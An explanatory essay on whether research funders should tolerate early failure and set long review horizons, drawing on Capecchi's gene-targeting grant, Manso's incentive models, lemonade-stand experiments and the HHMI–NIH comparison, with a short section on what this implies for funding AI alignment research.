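# Failure tolerance and long review horizons in breakthrough research, and what they imply for alignment funding

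## What are failure tolerance and long review horizons?

Failure tolerance is a funder's willingness to keep supporting a researcher or project after disappointing early results. A review horizon is the time between the start of funding and the first review that can end it. Some economists and research funders think scientists make more breakthroughs when funders tolerate early failure and set long review horizons. Others favor starting many projects and stopping most of them quickly. Both sides accept that nobody can reliably tell at the outset which unusual projects will work.

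### Mario Capecchi's grant

In 1980 Mario Capecchi, a molecular geneticist at the University of Utah, applied for a grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main agency for funding medical research. He proposed three projects, two of which built on his earlier work. The third was gene targeting, which meant putting a designed piece of DNA into a mammalian cell so that it would replace the matching gene in the cell's own chromosome. Cells can swap stretches of closely matching DNA, a process called homologous recombination, and Capecchi hoped to use it to alter any chosen gene. The reviewers liked the first two projects but thought the third was not worth pursuing, because the new DNA had so little chance of finding its match in the genome.

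Capecchi took the money and put almost all the effort into the third project. As Capecchi explained in *Gene Targeting*, the approach was to design experiments that could detect even very rare targeting events, and to work on raising the rate once there was an event to study. By 1984 the laboratory had shown that gene targeting was feasible in cultured cells. NIH reviewers were enthusiastic about the new application, and their critique began, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." In 2007 Capecchi shared the Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine with Martin Evans and Oliver Smithies for the techniques used to make "knockout" mice, in which researchers disable a chosen gene to learn what it does.

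Retellings tend to make NIH look worse than it was. Fredholm (2007) wrote in *Popular information*, the Nobel committee's version for general readers, that NIH rejected the application, but Capecchi wrote only that "this part" of it was turned down. Jeremy Berg, a former director of the National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS), the part of NIH that paid for the work, gave the fullest correction. In Berg, Khanduja and Buck's exchange, *A Reality-Based View of Government Funding of Science*, he reported that the proposal got a very good overall score and full funding. NIGMS (2007) also dated its support for Capecchi from 1968, so he was not an outsider.

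The reviewers had reason to be skeptical. Capecchi later found that for every piece of DNA that landed on its target, about a thousand landed somewhere at random. But the reviewers underrated the chance of finding a few rare cells among a great many. In *Adapt*, the economics writer Tim Harford asks readers to imagine designing a review system for public money from scratch. They would want a clear plan, an expert check, some preliminary results and a look at progress every few years, and they would end up with the system whose reviewers tried to stop Capecchi. Harford complains that under such a system, researchers have to be stubborn to do this kind of work.

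So a competent panel can advise against a project that turns out very well, and a researcher with discretion over the money can keep it going. The case is weaker evidence for patient funding than people often suppose, because Capecchi made the breakthrough on a four-year grant with an unforgiving review at the end. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009), an economic study of research funding that opens with this story, quotes Capecchi calling the choice "a big gamble", because the NIH money would have stopped if he had no strong data by the deadline.

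One success also doesn't show how often defying reviewers works. If fifty scientists had defied their reviewers as Capecchi did and forty-nine had lost their grants, the fiftieth would still have a Nobel Prize and a good story. We don't hear about scientists who obeyed their reviewers and dropped excellent work, since nobody knows what they would have found. It is also unclear how much gene targeting depended on Capecchi's nerve. Capecchi believed that nobody would be talking about gene targeting today without those data, but Smithies was working towards targeted changes separately, and in 1987 both of them altered the same gene in mouse embryonic stem cells. Stopping Capecchi might have delayed gene targeting by only a few years.

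Collecting more stories does not solve this problem. The Good Science Project's *Why Science Funders Should Try to Learn from Past Experience* (2023) lists more than a dozen, including Leroy Hood's automated DNA sequencer, which got some of the worst scores NIH had ever given. Its author concedes that these could be mere anecdotes, though he doubts it, and proposes comparing important work that funders turned down with similar applications from the same period. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether the reviewers missed a visible sign of promise or just had bad luck.

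### Exploration, early stopping and false kills

Exploration means trying an approach whose chance of success is unknown, while exploitation means repeating one whose chance is known. Capecchi's first two projects were close to exploitation, and the third was exploration. Neither is better in general, since much of the benefit of a discovery comes from the incremental work that follows it. Pierre Azoulay, one of the three economists, told MIT News that the right mix was an open question.

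A funder who wants exploration can be patient with a few researchers, or can follow an early-kill model, in which it starts many projects cheaply, reviews them early, and stops those that do not look promising. Either way, the funder has a termination threshold, the estimate of a project's worth below which it stops funding, though many funders never write theirs down. A failure-tolerant funder either sets this threshold low, so that a project can keep its funding after a bad result at any stage, or promises not to apply it for some years, which only delays the decision.

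The main danger of stopping projects early is the false kill, which means stopping a project that would have succeeded. Suppose a funder starts 100 projects, of which 10 would eventually succeed. An early review correctly passes 7 of those 10 and correctly fails 72 of the other 90. The funder stops 75 projects and saves most of the remaining cost, but makes 3 false kills. That may be well worth it, especially if the savings fund new projects. Now suppose good and bad projects look alike in their first year, so early results carry no information. Stopping 75 projects is then no better than choosing them at random, and the funder should expect to lose 7 or 8 of the 10 successes. The value of early review therefore depends heavily on how much a reviewer can learn early on, and early results are probably least informative in exploratory work.

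The opposite error is to keep funding a project that will never work. The Good Science Project argues that officials suffer consequences for funding projects that fail but never for rejecting good ones, which would push any public funder towards caution. Berg doubts that the pressure is so direct and knows of no congressional hearing about failed ideas at NIH. Khanduja and Buck admit they overstated the point slightly, but they cite public ridicule such as the "Golden Fleece" awards that Senator William Proxmire gave to research he thought absurd.

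### Four things that often come together

Discussions of patient funding usually focus on the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private non-profit organisation that supports biomedical scientists. HHMI typically appoints its investigators for five years, is lenient at the first review, lets them change direction, and funds them generously. The standard NIH grant, the R01, runs for three to five years, supports a particular project, and stops if the reviewers do not renew it. Azoulay and colleagues found that HHMI investigators went on to publish more very highly cited papers than similar NIH-funded scientists. Patience alone may not explain the difference, because HHMI's approach combines at least four features, namely the length of funding, leniency at review, freedom to change topic, and the amount of money. In *Funding Breakthrough Research at the National Institutes of Health*,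 a teaching case for management students, Azoulay (2015) notes that the study's budget data were too incomplete to separate the effect of the money from the effect of the rules.

Length and leniency are the easiest to confuse. A five-year grant with an unforgiving review at the end gives a researcher time but no leniency. NIH's MERIT awards work somewhat like this: they extend a grant by up to five years, but only for established grantees whose renewal applications score in the top percentile, so the extra time rewards past success. The NIH Director's Pioneer Award lasts five years and is not renewable, so its holders don't face a renewal review, but they also can't earn more funding through renewal. That missing reward matters because *Motivating Innovation* (Manso 2011), a theoretical paper on incentives, concludes that the best scheme combines tolerance of early failure with reward for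 long-term success. HHMI adds another kind of leniency called a phase-down, which continues funding for a fixed period (two years at HHMI) after a decision not to renew.

A funder can set a long review horizon and still give regular feedback. For example, it can discuss the work every few months while promising not to end the grant because of any discussion before the fifth year. Manso counts timely feedback, along with job security, among the essentials for motivating innovation.

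A grant can let researchers change topic even if it is short and doesn't tolerate failure. Berg recounts that Tom Cech had an NIH grant to purify the protein thought to cut and rejoin a particular RNA molecule. Cech's group discovered that the RNA did this by itself, with no protein. They pursued the discovery without amending the grant, and the reviewers at renewal were delighted. Khanduja and Buck reply that NIH policy requires prior approval for a change of scope, such as a change in a grant's specific aims. A biomedical researcher responded that the policy lists such changes only as possible signs of a change in scope, and that oversight is usually minimal. Practice seems looser than the written policy, though how much looser probably depends on the official in charge.

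More money can encourage exploration even if the rules stay the same. By Azoulay's figures, the average R01 grant in the mid-2010s was about $1.7 million over three to five years. A laboratory with several times that amount can run a safe project alongside a risky one and rely on the safe one to pass its next review.

Capecchi had about four years, little prospect of leniency, and an ordinary grant, but was free to spend it on the project the reviewers disliked. If the case supports any one of the four, it supports that freedom.

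### How researchers measure breakthroughs

To test these ideas, researchers usually count as breakthroughs the papers in the top 5% or top 1% of their field by citations. They compare each paper only with others from the same year, because older papers have had more time to collect citations. When Azoulay and colleagues set the thresholds in early 2008, a life-science paper from 1980 needed 98 citations to reach the top 5%, and one from 2000 needed 57. They excluded review articles, which collect citations without being original.

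The measure is objective and gives large samples, but it counts many papers that aren't breakthroughs. Useful routine work gets cited too, and a prestigious appointment may draw readers to an ordinary paper. "Top 1%" papers are also less rare than they sound. The HHMI investigators in the study averaged 21 each over their careers, and few people would credit each of them with 21 breakthroughs. The economists therefore also used the subject keywords attached to each paper to see whether scientists had moved into newer topics. This comes closer to measuring exploration, but it doesn't show whether the new topics were worth exploring.

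Prizes are a more credible measure of real breakthroughs, but they are too rare and come too late. The three laureates of 2007 did the honoured work between 1981 and 1989. In the HHMI study's samples, the averages imply one Nobel laureate among the 73 HHMI investigators and one among the 393 scientists in the comparison group, too few for a statistical comparison. Election to the US National Academy of Sciences is more common, but existing members elect new ones, and many existing members are HHMI investigators. Prizes are also hard to credit to a single funder. By 2007 Capecchi was an HHMI investigator and had been an NIH grantee for decades, so both organisations could claim credit for his prize.

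Experts can rate work early, before it has gathered any citations. Azoulay cites an analysis by Li and Agha (2014), who found that NIH reviewers' scores correlated strongly with later research success. But a panel can be right on average and still be wrong about the unusual cases, which are the ones at issue here. Even Berg, who defends NIH, accepts that most reviewers somewhat favour proposals that are almost certain to yield solid, incremental results. Ratings made years later avoid that problem but are prone to hindsight bias. It is also somewhat circular to use expert opinion to decide whether funders should defer less to expert opinion.

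### Why funders of alignment research face the choice

Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Some of it is close to exploitation, as when a team has a model that misbehaves on a known test and tries to lower its failure rate with training methods that have helped before. Other work is exploratory. Researchers try to read a system's aims from its internal computations, or to work out mathematically what would justify trusting a system more capable than its overseers. They do not know whether the approach can succeed, and they may not agree on what success would look like. Much of this work belongs to a research agenda, a connected set of questions and methods pursued over several years. The first years of an agenda may yield little beyond definitions and failed attempts.

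A patient funder may spend those years paying for an agenda that makes no progress, and an impatient one may cut off the agenda that mattered. Both must rely on citations and prizes that arrive late and on experts who disagree. Alignment funders also have a deadline that NIH did not have in 1980. AI timelines are estimates of when AI will reach a stated level of capability, such as automating AI research, and if they are short, a good result can come too late to use. Gene targeting took four years to work in cultured cells and about nine to produce the first reported mice. A funder who expects the decisive AI systems within five years would have had the cell result in time, but not the mice.

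## Why would tolerating early failure lead to more exploration?

One argument for tolerating failure is that, in innovative work, results are a poor guide to how well someone has worked. Holmström (1988), in *Agency Costs and Innovation*, formalized this with a model of a single project whose payoff is the researcher's effort plus luck. The funder sees the payoff but not the effort, and pays a salary plus a share of the payoff. A bigger share makes the researcher work harder, but it also makes their income depend more on luck, which they dislike.

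The best share is 1/(1 + rkσ²), where r is the researcher's aversion to risk, k is how steeply the cost of effort rises, and σ² is the variance of the luck. If r and k are both 1, the best share is one half for a project with a variance of 1 and one tenth for a project with a variance of 9. Innovation involves a lot of luck, so its rewards should depend only weakly on results.

Weak rewards also reduce effort, so Holmström concluded that a funder who tolerates failure has to watch the work more closely. He doubted that large organisations could do this well. Supervisors who don't bear the consequences of their judgments may favour people they like, so the organisation makes them rely on records that anyone can check, and such records suit routine work. He preferred a monitor like a venture capitalist, who has money at stake, but public science funders have no close equivalent.

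Holmström's argument supports giving less weight to all results, including late successes. It doesn't explain why a funder should forgive early failures and then reward later success. The researcher in his model only decides how hard to work, and never learns anything that would change the plan.

### When a new method is worth trying

Manso added learning by starting from the bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses between a slot machine whose odds are known and one whose odds can only be learned by playing it. His model has two periods, and work in each either succeeds or fails. A researcher can use a known method or try a new one, which looks worse at first but will look better than the known method if it succeeds once.

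Suppose the known method succeeds with probability 0.5. The new method has a 3 in 7 chance of being good, which means it succeeds with probability 0.7. Otherwise it never works. The researcher can't tell in advance whether it is good, so the chance of success on the first try is 3/7 × 0.7, or 0.3. One success proves that the method is good and raises the chance of success on the next try to 0.7, while one failure lowers it to about 0.13.

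The researcher tries the new method once, keeps it if it succeeds, and otherwise goes back to the known method. Trying it lowers the chance of success in the first period from 0.5 to 0.3. But three times in ten the trial succeeds, and the chance of success is then 0.2 higher in every later period, an average gain of 0.06 per later period. Over T periods, exploring therefore changes the expected number of successes by (T − 1) × 0.06 − 0.2. This is −0.14 for two periods, −0.02 for four and +0.04 for five, so exploring increases expected successes only if there are at least five periods.

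This reason for long horizons does not depend on incentives. It would apply even to a researcher spending their own money, but it disappears if a deadline removes the later periods. Having more users has the same effect as having more time. If four researchers could all use the method in the second period, a trial by one of them would be worthwhile, since 4 × 0.06 is more than 0.2. Manso similarly argues that a team should sacrifice more early output than a lone worker because everyone benefits from the discovery.

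The researcher in this example gives up on the new method after one failure. Trying it again would mean giving up 0.37 of an expected success, which would be worthwhile only if at least 15 more periods followed. So the funder is tolerating a failed attempt, not paying the researcher to persist with the method. Persistence makes more sense when a single failure is weak evidence against a method, as it was for Capecchi, who was looking for an event he expected to be very rare.

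### A contract that makes exploring worthwhile

Now suppose a funder pays the researcher and can't see which method they use. The researcher can also shirk, which takes no effort and still succeeds with probability 0.2. Both methods cost 1 unit of effort, and pay can't go below zero. Over two periods exploring produces 0.86 successes on average and the known method produces 1, so the funder must want exploration for the sake of later users. (Apart from the shirking figure, the probabilities are the ones Manso uses in his charts. He sets shirking at 0.25, which would make all the payments below somewhat larger.)

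Neither a fixed salary nor a flat payment per success gets the researcher to explore. On a fixed salary, the researcher shirks. A payment of 3.33 per success is just enough to prevent that, because working with the known method raises the chance of success by 0.3 and takes effort the researcher values at 1. But the researcher then sticks with the known method, since exploring takes the same effort and yields fewer successes. A higher payment would only make the known method more attractive relative to exploring.

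Manso's formulas give the cheapest contract that motivates exploration. It pays about 0.56 after a first failure and 3.33 more if a success follows. It pays 11.1 for two successes and nothing for a success followed by a failure.

| Results in the two periods | Chance if the researcher explores | Chance with the known method | Chance if they shirk first, then use the known method | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
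| Success, success | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 11.1 |
| Success, failure | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Failure, success | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 3.89 |
| Failure, failure | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.56 |

Each of the three plans leaves the researcher with 1.89 after the cost of effort, so they have no reason to avoid exploring, and any small extra inducement to explore would lead them to choose it. The funder pays 3.89 on average, whereas inducing the known method would have cost 3.33.

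Oddly, a researcher who fails twice is paid more than one who succeeds and then fails. This is because the funder uses the results as evidence of what the researcher did. Someone who has found a good new method will usually succeed with it again, so a success followed by a failure is less common among explorers (9%) than among people who played safe (25%). Two failures are more common among explorers, so the funder pays more for them as evidence that the researcher took the risk it wanted, even though it doesn't value the failures themselves.

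Paying for failure also attracts shirkers, who fail most often. This is why the payment for failure is small and the payment for two successes has to be so large.

The funder pays a bonus for early failure only when exploration is what Manso calls "radical", meaning that a first failure is better evidence of exploring than two successes are. This example is radical because exploring makes a first failure 1.4 times as likely as the known method does, and two successes only 0.84 times as likely. When exploration is more moderate, the funder pays nothing for failure and relies on a larger reward for lasting success. In both cases, an early success earns nothing until a second one confirms it. This last result depends partly on there being only two possible outcomes, and Manso accepts that a funder might reward a very big early success immediately.

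Few funders pay scientists by the result. The rewards they control are mostly renewals, larger budgets and prestige. A generous renewal after several years of good work is the closest equivalent to the 11.1 payment, and a phase-down is a little like the payment after failure. The precise numbers don't apply to grants, but the order of the payments might.

### Commitment and feedback

The contract works only if the researcher believes the funder will honour it. After a first success, the new method succeeds with probability 0.7, against 0.2 for shirking, so a payment of 2 instead of 11.1 would be enough to keep the researcher working. A funder that can rewrite the terms will be tempted to cut the payment, and a researcher who expects the cut will not explore.

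In this example, no series of one-period contracts can get the researcher to explore. Someone who uses the known method a third of the time and shirks otherwise will succeed with probability 0.3, the same as someone trying the new method, for a third of the effort. The funder can't tell the two apart from first-period results, so it has to wait for the second period and be able to promise in advance to pay then. Manso shows that short contracts can work if the new method takes much less effort than the known one (less than about 45% as much, with these numbers), but even then they cost more than a long contract. Short contracts do just as well as long ones at getting the researcher to use the known method.

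A funder can make its promise to tolerate failure credible through a formal contract, tenure, or a reputation for keeping its word. Manso retells a case from Bank of America, which turned 25 branches into laboratories for new services and told the team to aim for a failure rate of 30%. In the first year, only 10% of the experiments failed. The team's leader explained, "If we have too many failures, we just won't be accepted." The bank's executives considered raising the target to 40%, but the team might not have believed that target either.

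Feedback matters because the researcher has to know whether the trial worked. Often they can see for themselves, but Manso also considers a funder who is better placed to judge, such as an investor who knows the market. If that funder says nothing, the researcher can't keep the new method after a success and drop it after a failure. Their best option after a trial is then to return to the known method whatever the result, which yields 0.8 successes instead of 0.86 and loses the entire benefit of exploring. But when the funder wants the researcher to use the known method, it does best to say nothing, because the researcher has nothing to adjust.

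### Why the threat of termination can help or hinder

Manso finds that threatening to stop funding after early failure discourages both shirking, because shirkers fail most often, and exploring, because explorers fail more often than people who use the known method. Which effect matters more depends on what the researcher would otherwise be tempted to do. The result is therefore more mixed than people often suggest when they cite it as showing that funders should not make this threat.

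In the example, the researcher is tempted to play safe, and the threat of dismissal strengthens that temptation. A researcher who keeps the post after a first failure can expect to earn 0.67 in the second period, net of effort. If the funder plans to dismiss them instead, it has to make up that loss with severance pay, which raises the payment after a first failure from 0.56 to 1.22. The funder still saves the second-period wages, but the severance offsets some of that saving. It can therefore be right for the funder to promise to keep researchers it would later prefer to dismiss.

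If the new method took only 0.8 units of effort, perhaps because the researcher enjoys it, shirking would be more tempting than playing safe. The threat would then lower the payment needed for two successes from 8.24 to 7.64.

Many scientists would probably rather work on a new idea than repeat an old one, which weakens the case against termination. But a laboratory that needs publishable results by a certain date has a strong reason to choose safe projects, whatever its members enjoy. The theory doesn't determine which of these matters more in a given field. It also covers only how termination affects the researcher's choice. A funder has a separate reason to keep the option of ending a project, since it can spend the money elsewhere.

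### The lemonade-stand experiment

Psychologists had doubted for decades that paying for results helps creative work. *Incentives for Innovation*, a chapter by Ederer and Manso surveying the research, describes a 1962 experiment in which people had to fix a candle to a vertical screen using only a book of matches and a box of tacks. The solution was to use the box as a shelf. People offered a reward took longer to find it than people offered nothing.

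The problem might be how the reward is structured. *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2013) tested this by having people run a simulated lemonade stand for 20 periods. In each period they chose a location, a price, a colour, and how much sugar and lemon to use, with more than six million possible combinations. In a letter, the previous manager recommended selling strong, expensive green lemonade in the business district, but mentioned never having tried anywhere else. The best strategy was to sell sweet, cheap pink lemonade at the school. *Fostering innovation* (Matthewes, Nassar and Zihlmann, 2022), which reused the game, gives the highest possible profit per period as 100 in the business district and 200 at the school. Moving to the school without changing the recipe and price did not increase profit, so people who explored usually did badly at first.

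The experiment had 379 participants, 293 of them in the five main groups. Ederer and Manso assigned them at random, and only the pay differed between groups. The exploration contract paid half of the profits from the last ten periods and nothing for the first ten. Two other groups had the same contract, but their game would end after ten periods if they had earned less than 800 francs ($8). One of these groups would then get 250 francs in severance pay.

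| Pay | People | Choices outside the business district, first ten periods | At the school in the last period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration contract | 47 | 82% | 80% |
| Fixed wage | 51 | 60% | 60% |
| Half of all profits | 46 | 51% | 40% |
| Exploration contract with threat of termination | 71 | 47% | 45% |
| The same, with severance pay | 78 | 59% | 65% |

The fixed-wage group is the most informative, because a fixed wage tolerates failure completely. They explored more than people on pay for performance, but they spent less time on their decisions, and only 55% kept careful records, compared with 82% under the exploration contract. Tolerance seems to have made them willing to experiment without making them care much what they found. People on the exploration contract worked hard even in the first ten periods, when they were earning nothing, presumably because what they learned would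 pay off later.

The results for termination are less solid than they look in the table. The 45% and 65% exclude everyone whose game ended early, 13 people without severance pay and 21 with it. If all of them count as having missed the school, the figures fall to roughly 37% and 47%. When Ederer and Manso compared everyone's location at the tenth period, the threat of termination still reduced the share at the school, but the benefit of severance pay was no longer statistically significant. The evidence that severance pay increased exploration itself is better. Exploration rose from 47% to 59% of early choices, still well below the 82% without any threat.

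The harm from the threat also depended on where the cutoff was. Ederer and Manso point out that people could reach 800 francs without exploring. If the cutoff had been 1,200, nobody could have reached it in the business district, and the same threat would probably have pushed people to look for a better location. A funder that stops projects for lacking a steady flow of papers is using a cutoff like the 800-franc one, while a funder that stops projects for being unambitious is using something closer to the 1,200-franc one.

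### What a one-hour game can show about research

The experiment's strength is that it assigned people to contracts at random, so the pay caused the difference. When a funder chooses its own grantees, it is hard to tell whether patience produced the good work or the funder picked good people. The pay could still have worked by giving people a hint, since an offer to pay only for later profits suggests that there is something to find. Ederer and Manso checked this by showing 70 people both contracts and rolling a die to assign one to each person. The gap remained, with 69% of those on the exploration contract ending at the school, compared with 39% of those on pay for performance.

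But the designers had put a better location in the game, so exploring was a good idea, whereas a researcher may spend years looking for something that isn't there. Players also saw their exact profits after every period, so nobody had to argue about whether an attempt had failed. And ten bad periods took a player perhaps half an hour, while a researcher who fails for five years may lose their career.

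In a second, smaller experiment, Ederer and Manso had 30 people play a gold-prospecting game modelled closely on the two-period theory. Players could stay at home, dig in a mountain that paid half the time, or try a second mountain that paid either always or never. When the second mountain had a 35% chance of always paying, 24 of the 30 tried it first under the exploration contract, against 9 under pay for performance, and the exploration contract earned the funder slightly more (91 against 87). When the chance was 5%, the exploration contract earned the funder much less (59 against 76), and more than half of the players stayed at home in the first period. Tolerating early failure earns the funder less when there is little worth finding, because people then use the tolerance to do nothing.

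I would be cautious about the size of the effects as well.

In an experiment by Matthewes and colleagues, 30 students in Strasbourg played the game on ordinary pay-for-performance terms and averaged a profit of 146 in the last period. In the original experiment, the pay-for-performance group averaged 111 and the exploration group averaged 140. The samples are small and the two versions differed in some details, but the comparison suggests that pay for performance doesn't always suppress exploration as much as it did in the original. *Replication of "Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?"* (Huang, 2025) is a registered plan for a direct replication with at least 379 people in China and 144 in the United States, which should help clarify this. The registry still listed it as ongoing in March 2026.

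The game is therefore decent evidence for research funders that people explore less when failing early loses them money, and explore carelessly when nobody rewards them for later success. It provides no estimate of how many more breakthroughs a patient funder should expect.

### Does interim evidence of progress change the argument?

In the Nintil blog post *Fund People, not Projects V* (2021), José Luis Ricón objects that the funder in Manso's model sees only success or failure, while a real funder can read interim reports, look at prototypes and ask why an experiment didn't work. A year into a hard mathematical problem, a researcher may have no solution, but colleagues who have tried similar problems can often tell whether the attempts were sensible. They might even worry if there were too few failures. Ricón could not think of any long project that would have been impossible to assess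 along the way, and suggests that a series of shorter grants with milestones could serve the same purpose as one long grant.

Manso partly anticipated this. He says a funder that gets a noisy signal of what the researcher is doing should base some of the pay on that signal, and more of it as the signal improves. Rewards for results keep the same pattern unless the funder can see the researcher's choices perfectly. In the worked example, a funder with perfect sight could pay for the effort itself, at a cost of 2 instead of 3.89. So a funder with better reviewers needs to rely less on tolerating failure.

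To solve Manso's problem, reviewers only have to tell whether someone is seriously exploring, which is often feasible. Predicting whether the approach will work is much harder. Capecchi's reviewers could easily have confirmed that he was attempting gene targeting, but they would still have advised him to stop. If a milestone review ends grants based on such predictions, researchers again face the threat of termination, and they face it sooner.

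Ricón accepts that milestones suit some work badly. He imagines a scientist who needs five years to build a cheaper tool for measuring chemical marks on DNA, and five more to make an important discovery with it. Reviewers who see only the tool may be unimpressed, so the scientist may choose a lesser project that looks good after five years. He proposes that one panel hear the whole plan at the start and guarantee funding for the second five years if the tool works. This keeps the milestone but relies on the kind of long-term commitment that Manso recommends.

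Reporting may do harm even when nothing depends on it. Matthewes and colleagues asked some of their lemonade sellers to describe their strategy every three periods until the twelfth, hoping that attention to the process would make them bolder. The reports didn't affect pay, and nobody read them during the game. Sellers who wrote reports ended with an average profit of 133, compared with 146 for those who didn't. With 30 people in each group, the difference could easily be chance, and it was already visible in the first period, before anyone had written a report. Perhaps expecting to explain themselves made people more cautious, but the experiment was too small to tell.

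## How did HHMI investigators compare with NIH grantees?

Economists can rarely assign working scientists to contracts at random, so the best-known evidence from real careers compares people who already worked under different rules. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay and colleagues compared biomedical scientists whom HHMI appointed in the mid-1990s with accomplished scientists who relied on NIH grants. By their preferred estimate, an HHMI appointment led to 39% more papers and nearly twice as many papers in the top 1% by citations. A simpler method cuts the estimated increase in top-1% papers by more than half. HHMI's skill at choosing people, its larger budgets and its prestige could each explain some of the rest.

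### Two ways to fund a laboratory

To apply for an NIH grant, a scientist wrote a detailed proposal for a specific project, and a committee of other scientists, called a study section, judged it. Azoulay's teaching case describes the process. Three members read each proposal closely, assessing its importance, method and novelty as well as the team and their workplace. The full committee then discussed roughly the better half of the proposals, and each member scored them from 1.0 (best) to 5.0 (worst). The NIH institute responsible for the topic funded proposals in order of rank until its money ran out. Committees weighed preliminary results heavily, so scientists often won grants for work they had largely finished. Grantees also filed annual reports, which NIH officials checked against the original aims.

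HHMI selected individual scientists. In the 1990s they could not apply themselves. Universities nominated them, and HHMI gave each university very few nominations. The judges first narrowed the list using candidates' records. They took NIH funding as a sign that someone could manage a laboratory, and they looked for an important paper that the candidate had published without their former supervisor as a co-author. The winners became HHMI employees but stayed at their universities. According to Kreeger's *Hughes Institute Moves To Bolster Female And Minority Participation*, HHMI paid for their salaries, staff and equipment and required them to spend 75% of their time on research.

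José Luis Ricón compared the paperwork in an earlier post on Nintil, from around 2020. HHMI asked candidates for a résumé and about 3,000 words on their plans, while a sample R01 application was more than five times as long. The comparison is recent, but it reflects an older difference in what the reviewers were judging.

| | NIH R01 grant | HHMI appointment |
|---|---|---|
| What the funder chose | A project | A person |
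| Usual term | Three to five years | Five years |
| First renewal | Same standard as any other review | Lenient |
| Feedback | Some, during renewal | Detailed, from eminent scientists |
| After a failed renewal | Funding stopped | Two more years of funding |

HHMI appointments and NIH R01 grants were closer in length than people often assume. Azoulay and colleagues wrote that a typical R01 lasted only three years, and Ricón objected that fewer than 10% of R01s are that short. Both may be right about different periods, since the Azoulay figures covered grants that began between about 1970 and 2002, and NIH has lengthened its grants over time. This matters when using the study to criticize NIH today, because a five-year R01 has the same review horizon as the HHMI appointments in the study. The two funders still behave differently when the five years are up.

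### How forgiving was HHMI?

HHMI ended 15.5% of appointments at the first review and 28.3% at the second. By contrast, Ricón puts the chance of renewing an R01 at about 30%, although an NIH-funded scientist could revise a failed application, or hold several grants and lose only one.

Azoulay and colleagues also found that scientists' achievements since appointment predicted who kept their place at the second review but not at the first. This fits investigators' belief that reviewers at the first renewal mainly wanted to see new projects with uncertain payoffs.

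An investigator who failed the first review still had seven years of funding in total because of the phase-down. But if the two rates applied one after the other, about 61% of investigators passed both reviews, and the other 39% had lost their appointments by about the tenth year. This arrangement is fairly close to the contract in Manso's theory.

The evidence that the first review ignored achievement is weak. If the percentages describe the 73 investigators in the study, HHMI ended about 11 appointments at the first review and 17 at the second. With 11 cases, a link between achievement and renewal would be hard to detect. Reviewers also had ten years of work to judge at the second review, so the record may have predicted their decisions better because it was more informative. The termination rates are better evidence that the first review was more lenient. Everyone at the second review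 had passed the first, so they should have been a stronger group, yet HHMI dropped a larger share of them.

### How the study compared the scientists

Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 investigators who joined HHMI between 1993 and 1995 with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won competitive prizes early in their careers. Ordinary NIH grantees would have made a poor comparison because HHMI's standard for appointment was far higher than NIH's for a grant.

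Before their appointment, the HHMI investigators were already ahead of even the prize-winning controls. Ricón calculated from the study's averages that they had published 1.3 times as many papers as the controls and 2.3 times as many in the top 1%. Every HHMI investigator had at least one paper in the top 5%, while some controls had none.

To make the groups more alike, the economists estimated each scientist's chance of an HHMI appointment from measurable factors such as NIH funding, career age, type of laboratory, and number of high-impact papers as last author (in biology, usually the head of the laboratory). They then dropped scientists whose chances were so high or so low that they had no real counterparts in the other group, which left 417 of the original 466.

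Next they gave more weight to controls who resembled HHMI appointees. This method is called propensity-score weighting, where the propensity score is a person's estimated chance of appointment. A common formula gives a control with chance p a weight of p/(1 − p), so someone with a 50% chance counts as one person and someone with a 10% chance counts as one ninth. After weighting, the controls should match the investigators on average in everything used to estimate that chance, but they may still differ in other ways.

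The last part of the method, differences in differences, uses the controls to estimate what would have happened without HHMI. Suppose the investigators' output rises by 60% after appointment, while the controls' output rises by 20% over the same years. The estimated effect is 1.6/1.2, or an increase of 33%. A permanent difference in ability cancels out, because it raises output both before and after appointment. But if HHMI picked people who were already improving faster, the estimated effect would include that faster improvement. Azoulay reports that the weighted groups' output moved roughly in parallel before appointment, which is reassuring.

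### What changed after appointment

The table gives the preferred estimates. The last column divides each one by the 39% growth in total output. This shows only roughly how the mix of papers changed, because the economists estimated each effect separately.

| Type of paper | Change in number | Implied change in share of all papers |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | +39% | – |
| Top 5% by citations | +55% | +12% |
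| Top 1% by citations | about +97% | +42% |
| Flops | +35% | −3% |

Flops and hits both became more common. A flop is a paper cited less, after adjusting for year, than any the scientist published before appointment, and a hit is one cited more than any of them.

People have sometimes misreported the largest estimate, which is that HHMI's grants led scientists to publish 96% more highly cited papers. The essay *We Need a New Science of Progress*, which Ricón quotes, said the grants made scientists 96% more likely to produce breakthrough work, but most of these scientists would have published some highly cited papers anyway.

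HHMI investigators had 35% more flops among 39% more papers, so the fraction of papers that flopped hardly changed, although Ricón lists a higher fraction of poorly cited work among the findings. Azoulay and colleagues treat the flops as a sign that investigators took more risks. If the scientists had simply become better at everything, their share of flops should have fallen. Instead it stayed about the same while their share of top papers rose, which suggests somewhat more variable work. That is a weaker finding than "HHMI investigators fail more often". It also depends heavily on the weighting, because by definition nobody can have a flop before appointment, so there is no earlier difference to subtract.

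The investigators also changed topics more than the controls did. Their subject keywords were more likely to change after appointment, and before any adjustment, the overlap between their earlier and later keywords was about 18% lower than among the controls. A wider range of journals cited their work. Their keywords were also newer than the controls', but this is weak evidence that they moved to the frontier. Ricón points out that the effect on keyword age was not statistically significant under plain differences in differences, and on his reading the other estimates were about 0.027 years, or ten days.

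Many HHMI investigators kept applying for NIH grants, and NIH reviewers gave their applications worse scores after the appointment. This may be because the proposals had become more adventurous and the reviewers disliked that. But the reviewers may also have felt that HHMI scientists didn't need the money, or the scientists may have taken less care over applications they no longer depended on.

Azoulay graphs the average number of top-5% papers per year, with the controls weighted to resemble the investigators. For the first three years after appointment, the controls were slightly ahead, but the difference was not statistically significant. The HHMI group moved ahead only after four to five years. Manso's theory predicts a slow start like this. An evaluation of HHMI after three years would have found no benefit.

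### Did HHMI choose people who would have done well anyway?

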